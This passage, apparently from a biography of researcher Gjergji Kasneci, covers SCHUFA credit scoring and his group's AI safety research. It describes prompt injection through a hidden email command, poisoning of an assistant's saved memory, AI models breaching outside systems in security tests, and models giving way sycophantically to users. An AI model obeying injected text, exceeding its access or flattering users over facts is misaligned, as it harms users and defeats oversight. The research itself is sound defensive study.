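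Real deletion requests are unlikely to be this harmful. The program had access to all the data and selected its targets, and random deletions always did much less damage. According to the team's analysis, the most harmful deletions remove data on unusual people whose outcomes the model predicts badly. The advice is also fragile by design, because it is meant to require as little change as possible, so a person who follows it ends up only just past the threshold.

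Pawelczyk and colleagues suggested leaving the most influential records out of the training data from the start. In a first test, this lowered the failure rate by up to six percentage points, which is small compared with 95%. They also expected differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one person's data, to help, but they did not test it. *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation and the Right to be Forgotten* (2023) addressed the conflict between the two rights soon afterwards.

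Pawelczyk, Kasneci and three others studied the related problem that people rarely follow advice exactly. Someone told to save $600 may save only $550. Advice with a safety margin is more likely to work despite such shortfalls, but it is harder to follow.

### Criticism of the score and the professorship

The experiments on counterfactual advice used public data sets rather than SCHUFA's score, so people in Germany could not use the results to find out why SCHUFA had given them a particular rating.

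In December 2018, nine months after the Tübingen agreement, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues objected to the secrecy of credit scoring. Gigerenzer and Gert Wagner had led the work on a report about scoring for Germany's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs. Under a 2014 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, credit bureaus did not have to explain how they calculated scores. In a representative survey for the council, two out of three people wrongly thought that their job and wealth affected their credit score. Gigerenzer and colleagues wanted the law to make bureaus disclose every attribute they used and its weight.

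The usual objections to disclosure are that it would reveal trade secrets and let people manipulate their scores. They replied that bureaus could keep their source code secret, and that it would be good if people paid their bills sooner to improve their scores. Manipulation is a problem only if a score relies on attributes that do not cause good or bad payment behaviour.

On transparency, SCHUFA says that its staff are always in control, that independent outside experts have confirmed the quality of its methods, and that it has disclosed those methods to the data protection authority. This gives some reason to think that the score predicts reasonably well, but it doesn't help someone whom a bank has just turned down. Gigerenzer and colleagues also had doubts about the experts, because the bureaus commissioned and paid for their reports.

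The professorship raised a separate concern because a company was paying for research on its own field. The main dispute over industry money at Tübingen was about Cyber Valley, an AI research alliance of the state government, the Max Planck Society, two universities and companies such as Amazon and Bosch. The university described the SCHUFA agreement as part of the wider environment around Cyber Valley, but SCHUFA was not one of its founding companies.

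Marischka (2018), in *Cyber Valley*, wrote that students were outraged that large companies now had a say in who got professorships. In December 2018, students occupied a lecture hall. Marischka and Wetzel (2020), in *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz*, wrote that the protests led the rector, Bernd Engler, and two computer science professors to debate the critics in front of a full hall. The protesters wanted universities to have enough basic funding to do without private money. Engler had argued in the SCHUFA press release that Tübingen needed close exchange with industry to keep up internationally.

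Marischka and Wetzel's objection arguably applies with more force to SCHUFA's professorship, which they were not writing about, since the company both paid for the post and employed the man who held it. The published work partly supports the university's assurance of research freedom. The paper on data deletion, for instance, exposed a weakness in a technique that a credit bureau might well want to use. But a funder can influence which questions researchers ask. The 2020 method helps applicants adapt to the classifier as it is, while Gigerenzer and colleagues asked whether the public should be able to see the classifier at all.

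### The European rulings and the new score

In December 2023, after Kasneci had moved to Munich, the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the result. A bureau can therefore no longer argue that only the bank decides. People affected by such decisions have the right to ask for a human to step in and to contest the outcome.

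The court went further on 27 February 2025. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) describes the case. An Austrian phone company had refused to extend a woman's contract because her credit score was supposedly too low for a payment of €10 a month. When she asked the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet for her score, it sent her one that showed excellent creditworthiness but refused to explain further, citing trade secrets.

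The court held that she was entitled to understand the procedures and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A bureau could tell her the extent to which different data would have changed her score, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. Trade secrets did not justify a blanket refusal. In a dispute, the bureau could show the information to a court or authority, which would decide how much to pass on to her.

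Langenbucher and Bauer welcomed the stronger rights but saw a risk in this solution. If only the bureau has access to the model, it can choose the examples that make its decisions look best, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. In CARLA's results, different methods produced very different advice about the same model, which makes the concern more concrete. Langenbucher and Bauer proposed that a neutral body, probably a public authority, inspect the model and produce the explanations.

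In March 2026, almost four years after Kasneci gave up the technology post, SCHUFA introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 points. According to Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, it uses twelve criteria instead of about a hundred, and consumers are supposed to be able to follow the calculation.

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA still used other scoring models alongside its new score, including a separate one for mortgages. SCHUFA denied that it lacked transparency (dpa-AFX, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026). But a simple public score is of limited use to someone whose bank relies on a different one.

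That October, the Federal Court of Justice considered how much SCHUFA should have told people about how it calculated its old score, according to n-tv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026). Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026) reported that SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most since 20 November. This is close to what most of the advisory council called for in 2018, which was disclosure of the "essential" attributes. Gigerenzer and colleagues had wanted all attributes disclosed because they expected endless arguments over which ones were essential.

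## Language-model safety and policy work at TUM

Besides the research on attacks and factual reliability, TUM lists other AI safety work at Kasneci's chair, including measuring how confident a model should be in its answers, detecting when new data no longer resemble the training data, and tracking objects in video.

Most of this work concerns the behaviour of a single model. In July 2026, Gjergji and Enkelejda Kasneci argued that the greater danger often lies in the system around the model, including the people who use it and the organization they work for.

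### Errors that people stop noticing

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that safety work is good at catching shocking outputs but bad at catching errors that look like ordinary work. Organizations rarely adopt an obviously broken system, but people may stop checking one that is right 98 times out of 100, and then nobody catches the two errors. They worry most that AI makes people and institutions worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. They divide the problem into five layers.

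Epistemic integrity is about whether users can tell how well supported an answer is. A chatbot may link to a genuine report that doesn't support its claim, and the link makes the claim look checked. Kasneci and Kasneci want such systems to show the exact source passage, separate evidence from inference, and decline to answer when the evidence is weak. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means that users' trust in a system matches its reliability.

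Control integrity concerns whose instructions a system should follow. Language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, so a line hidden in an email, such as "forward this inbox to the following address", may work as a command. This attack is called prompt injection. The proposed remedy is to let the model only suggest actions, while a separate program with fixed rules decides whether they can go ahead. Low-risk actions could run automatically, while riskier ones would need a person's confirmation or an independent check.

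Temporal integrity is about safety over weeks and months. Some assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. If an attacker inserts a false note, the assistant may later treat it as fact. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend labelling each note with its source and an expiry date, and keeping different users' notes apart. They also want tests that run for more than 50 turns of conversation, because testing single replies would miss such problems.

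Organizational integrity means that an institution can still question the system and stop it. They call the typical failure "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally reviews the system's output but has no real power over it. They want organizations to test whether reviewers have enough time, evidence and authority.

Ecosystem integrity concerns shared information. As AI-written text fills the web, new models learn from it and search tools retrieve it. In experiments, repeated training on model output can cause rare cases to disappear from what models learn. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend preserving human-reviewed collections and tracking how much synthetic text goes into training and search. They describe the evidence on search as an early warning.

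### A reviewer who cannot refuse

Suppose a bank employee reviews 120 of a model's loan decisions a day, which leaves her four minutes for each, and approves 99% of them. This may mean that the model is very good or that she is only rubber-stamping its decisions. The indicators that Kasneci and Kasneci propose could help the bank find out. The results here are invented:

| Indicator | Result | Likely problem |
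|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 4 minutes, for files that take 15 minutes to read | Too little time |
| Planted errors caught | 2 of 20 | Wrong decisions get through |
| Refusals that change the outcome | 1 of 10, because her manager reverses the rest | Too little authority |

The planted errors are the most informative test of her checking, because the bank knows the right answer in advance. But even a reviewer who caught all 20 would be powerless if her manager kept reversing her decisions. The bank would then have to give her more time per file, access to the original evidence and a way to prevent her refusals from being overturned. It would also have to name someone responsible for the whole system and decide in advance the failure rate at which it would switch the model off.

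European law gives people the right to have someone step in when a credit score decides the outcome. The same test applies to this right, which is worth little if whoever steps in cannot change the decision.

Kasneci and Kasneci call their indicators illustrative. They give no general threshold for an acceptable result, and they acknowledge that the extra checks may take time and raise privacy problems.

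### How strong the argument is

The paper is a perspective piece that draws on other people's research. It doesn't estimate how common any of these failures is, and some of the evidence comes from simulations. Part of its thesis is that quiet failures are among the most consequential. To show this, Kasneci and Kasneci would need some idea of how often these failures happen and how much harm they do.

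They also say that work on misuse and catastrophic risk remains essential. But time and money for safety are limited, and the best reason to spend them on severe failures first is that some cannot be undone. A bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan, but recovering from a large enough disaster may be impossible.

This case grew stronger in 2026 when, within weeks of the paper's date, it emerged that AI models had entered real outside computer systems during security tests. These were dramatic failures, the kind the paper says already get most of the attention. They also support its advice on control, because the limits on the models' access had failed. The framework is therefore more convincing as a checklist for people who run AI systems than as a ranking of dangers.

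### How firmly models hold their facts

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci studied how much randomness can be added to a language model's word choices before its correct answers become wrong. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece from candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely candidate. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

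For each of five models and three sets of questions, the team selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at zero. They then raised the temperature to 2 in ten steps and asked every question ten times at each step. An answer "breaks" at the first temperature *t* where fewer than half the attempts are correct. In its simplest version, the robustness score is

f = (1 − H)(t + 1) − H / (t + 1)

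score = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

where *H* measures the model's uncertainty about its original answer, from 0 (certain) to 1. If *H* is 0.2 and the answer breaks at a temperature of 1, then *f* is 1.5 and the score is 0.71.

The average score was 0.76 for the smallest LLaMA model, 0.81 for a larger LLaMA and 0.94 for the largest Qwen model. A small Qwen model scored 0.86, better than a LLaMA model more than twice its size, so size alone does not determine robustness. Some of the smaller models lost over 60% of their accuracy as the temperature rose.

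The score partly measures how long the answers are. Numbers were the most robust and people's names the least, and the team suspected this was because names take more pieces of text, each of which can go wrong. The scale is also uneven, because the formula gives at most 0.8 to an answer that breaks within the tested range, while the team gave a 1 to answers that never broke.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested whether models kept to facts they knew under pressure from a person in conversation, which is different from keeping to them under randomness. Llama 3.2 3B knew the largest share of the answers at the start, 20.9%, but gave way on 95.8% of them. Among the Qwen models, the smallest gave way on 89.7% of the answers it knew and the largest on 55.4%.

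### Political leanings and the word "sycophancy"

Giving way like this resembles sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) looked for sycophancy in politics using the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government-run website where voters answer 38 statements with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" and see which parties gave the same answers. The team collected 418 statements from eleven elections and, in January 2025, put each statement to six commercial models ten times per model. Matching answers scored 1, opposite answers 0, and a neutral answer paired with "agree" or "disagree" 0.5.

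These are three of the models' average agreement scores with four of the parties:

| Model | Greens | SPD (centre-left) | CDU/CSU (conservative) | AfD (right-wing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 71.4% | 49.8% | 34.6% |
| Command R+ | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.4% | 60.5% | 53.6% | 45.8% |

A model that always answered "neutral" would score at least 50% with every party, which explains much of Claude's apparent balance. When the team counted only exact matches, Claude's agreement fell to 27.0% with the Greens and 5.5% with the AfD. A separate Wahl-O-Mat study, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), also found a leaning to the left, with agreement averaging over 75% for left-wing parties.

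The models were also poor at stating the parties' answers, especially those of the SPD and the CDU/CSU. For voters who ask a chatbot about party positions, this weakness may matter more than the chatbot's political leanings.

The team then introduced the user as a leading politician ("I am...") or told the model to play that politician ("You are..."). When the politician was from the CDU/CSU, agreement with the party rose by over 24% for GPT-4o, over 12% for Command R+ and about 2% for Claude 3 Sonnet. The two wordings had almost the same effect.

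The models' leanings did not disappear completely. Even with an AfD politician, GPT-4o's and Claude's answers agreed more with the CDU/CSU than with the AfD. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, counted this pattern against its prediction that "You are" prompts would make a model adapt fully. The 2025 version counted it as support, which does not fit the prediction as worded.

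Batzner and colleagues concluded that "sycophancy" was the wrong word and proposed "persona-based steerability" instead. Their test could not show how users perceived the answers or whether the model intended to flatter. They made a related point in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, a short paper on how hard it is to measure sycophancy without human judges.

This warning about the evidence is fair, but the similarity of the two results can also support the opposite conclusion. If a user says "I am a conservative politician" and the model answers as though it had been asked to play one, many people would call that sycophancy, whatever the cause.

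### Explanations that differ by gender

Kasneci's Tübingen group had worked on explaining automated decisions. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, asked whether such explanations are equally good for men and women. In their example, a medical AI system misdiagnoses a man and a woman who have identical symptoms. The explanation reveals the error in the woman's case but highlights plausible symptoms in the man's, so the doctor corrects only her diagnosis.

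The team tested six methods that score how much each word contributed to a model's output. Some of the data were sentence pairs that differed only in gender, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". The team used seven measures to assess how faithful the explanations were to the model, how simple they were, and how much they changed when the input was slightly altered.

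Of 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the genders. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a small effect. When the team trained two models from scratch on only the balanced sentence pairs, over 80% of runs still showed a significant difference, so biased training data cannot be the only cause.

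The headline figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. In the sentence pairs, the model's task was to identify the gender, so the explanations for the two groups explained different answers. Differences were less common in the other tasks. On data about reoffending, for instance, two of the faithfulness measures showed a significant difference in under 40% of runs. The models were also small, with at most about 355 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Neither gender consistently got worse explanations, and which one did often depended on the model.

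### From "ChatGPT for good?" to a warning about tutors

Kasneci's work on education began with "ChatGPT for good?", a broad joint paper from 2023 on opportunities and risks. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), he and Enkelejda Kasneci focus on one danger. They still cite the earlier paper for possible gains in engagement and learning, but argue that an AI tutor that gives in to a mistaken student is unsafe.

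They reason that students often have to confront a misconception before they can understand a subject. But companies train models partly on what people like, and people like agreement. Students also tend to trust a tutor and seldom check its answers.

To test this, the two built a benchmark called EduFrameTrap from 360 misconceptions in six subjects. Suppose a student thinks that a moving object always needs a force to keep it moving. The tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. Only the second reply counts. The student pushes back in one of three ways and with one of three levels of confidence, which makes 3,240 conversations. The main results come from 4,529 usable replies by two leading models of the time:

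| Type of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon that does not fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| "My notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| "Please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both models gave in about 14% of the time overall, but under different kinds of pressure, which a single score would have hidden. Students' confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2, while Claude gave in most often, 27.0% of the time, when unsure students used jargon.

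These figures depend heavily on who judges the replies. The same two models first assessed every reply. GPT-5.2 rated fewer than 3% of them as sycophantic, and none of its own, while Claude rated 14% as sycophantic. The two authors then reviewed the 530 replies on which the models disagreed and judged 520 of them sycophantic.

They also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and overturned ten. If that rate held for all such replies, the true figure would be about 23%, although 98 is a small sample. People without a stake in the benchmark would have been better judges, but the study did at least include the human check that Batzner and colleagues had called for.

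Kasneci and Kasneci discuss three objections to calling sycophancy in tutors a safety problem. Some people see it as a matter of quality and fear that the label would dilute the term "safety". Others might object that a tutor may have good reason to follow a teacher's conventions, or that blunt correction can discourage students. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that tact and deference are often appropriate, and count a reply as a failure only if the tutor endorses or seriously blurs a misconception after the student has pressed it to agree.

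This answers the last two objections better than the first. The argument that this is a safety problem depends on students keeping their misconceptions after such a conversation, and the authors acknowledge that the study does not show this.

### A plan for Europe

In February 2025, Kasneci and seven TUM colleagues published *Europe's AI Imperative*, a plan for European AI policy to follow the AI summit in Paris (Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues, 2025). They argue that Europe has strong research and many specialized companies but turns too little of its research into products. Investors put about eight times as much venture capital into AI in the United States as in the EU, and about twice as much in China. Europe makes under 10% of the world's computer chips. Kasneci and his colleagues cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which warned that heavy regulation was driving talent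 and investment away.

Their main proposals are:

- Raise Europe's share of chip production to at least 20%, and build more supercomputers that smaller companies can use.
- Set up a European AI Coordination Council to advise on common standards and promote a voluntary trust certificate.
- Let companies try out high-risk uses of AI in "light-touch" regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials.
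- Review definitions and risk levels every 18 months in fast-moving areas such as generative AI.
- Support smaller companies with tax credits, matching funds and vouchers, in preference to large direct subsidies.

The plan also includes audits of high-risk systems, labels on AI-generated content and easier visas for skilled workers.

Kasneci and colleagues say that Europe must match American and Chinese financial commitments, but they also cite DeepSeek-V3, a cheap and capable Chinese model, as proof that breakthroughs need not require enormous budgets. They don't say what their own proposals would cost. Their proposed council is inspired by DARPA, the American defence research agency, but it would mainly give advice, while DARPA has billions of dollars to spend on projects.

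The 2025 plan is also in some tension with Kasneci's later safety work. Its sandboxes are meant for quick prototyping in high-risk areas. But in their July 2026 paper, Kasneci and Kasneci describe some friction as a safety feature where AI shapes important decisions, and they call for minimum review times and fixed conditions for stopping a system. A sandbox could include both, but the plan requires neither.
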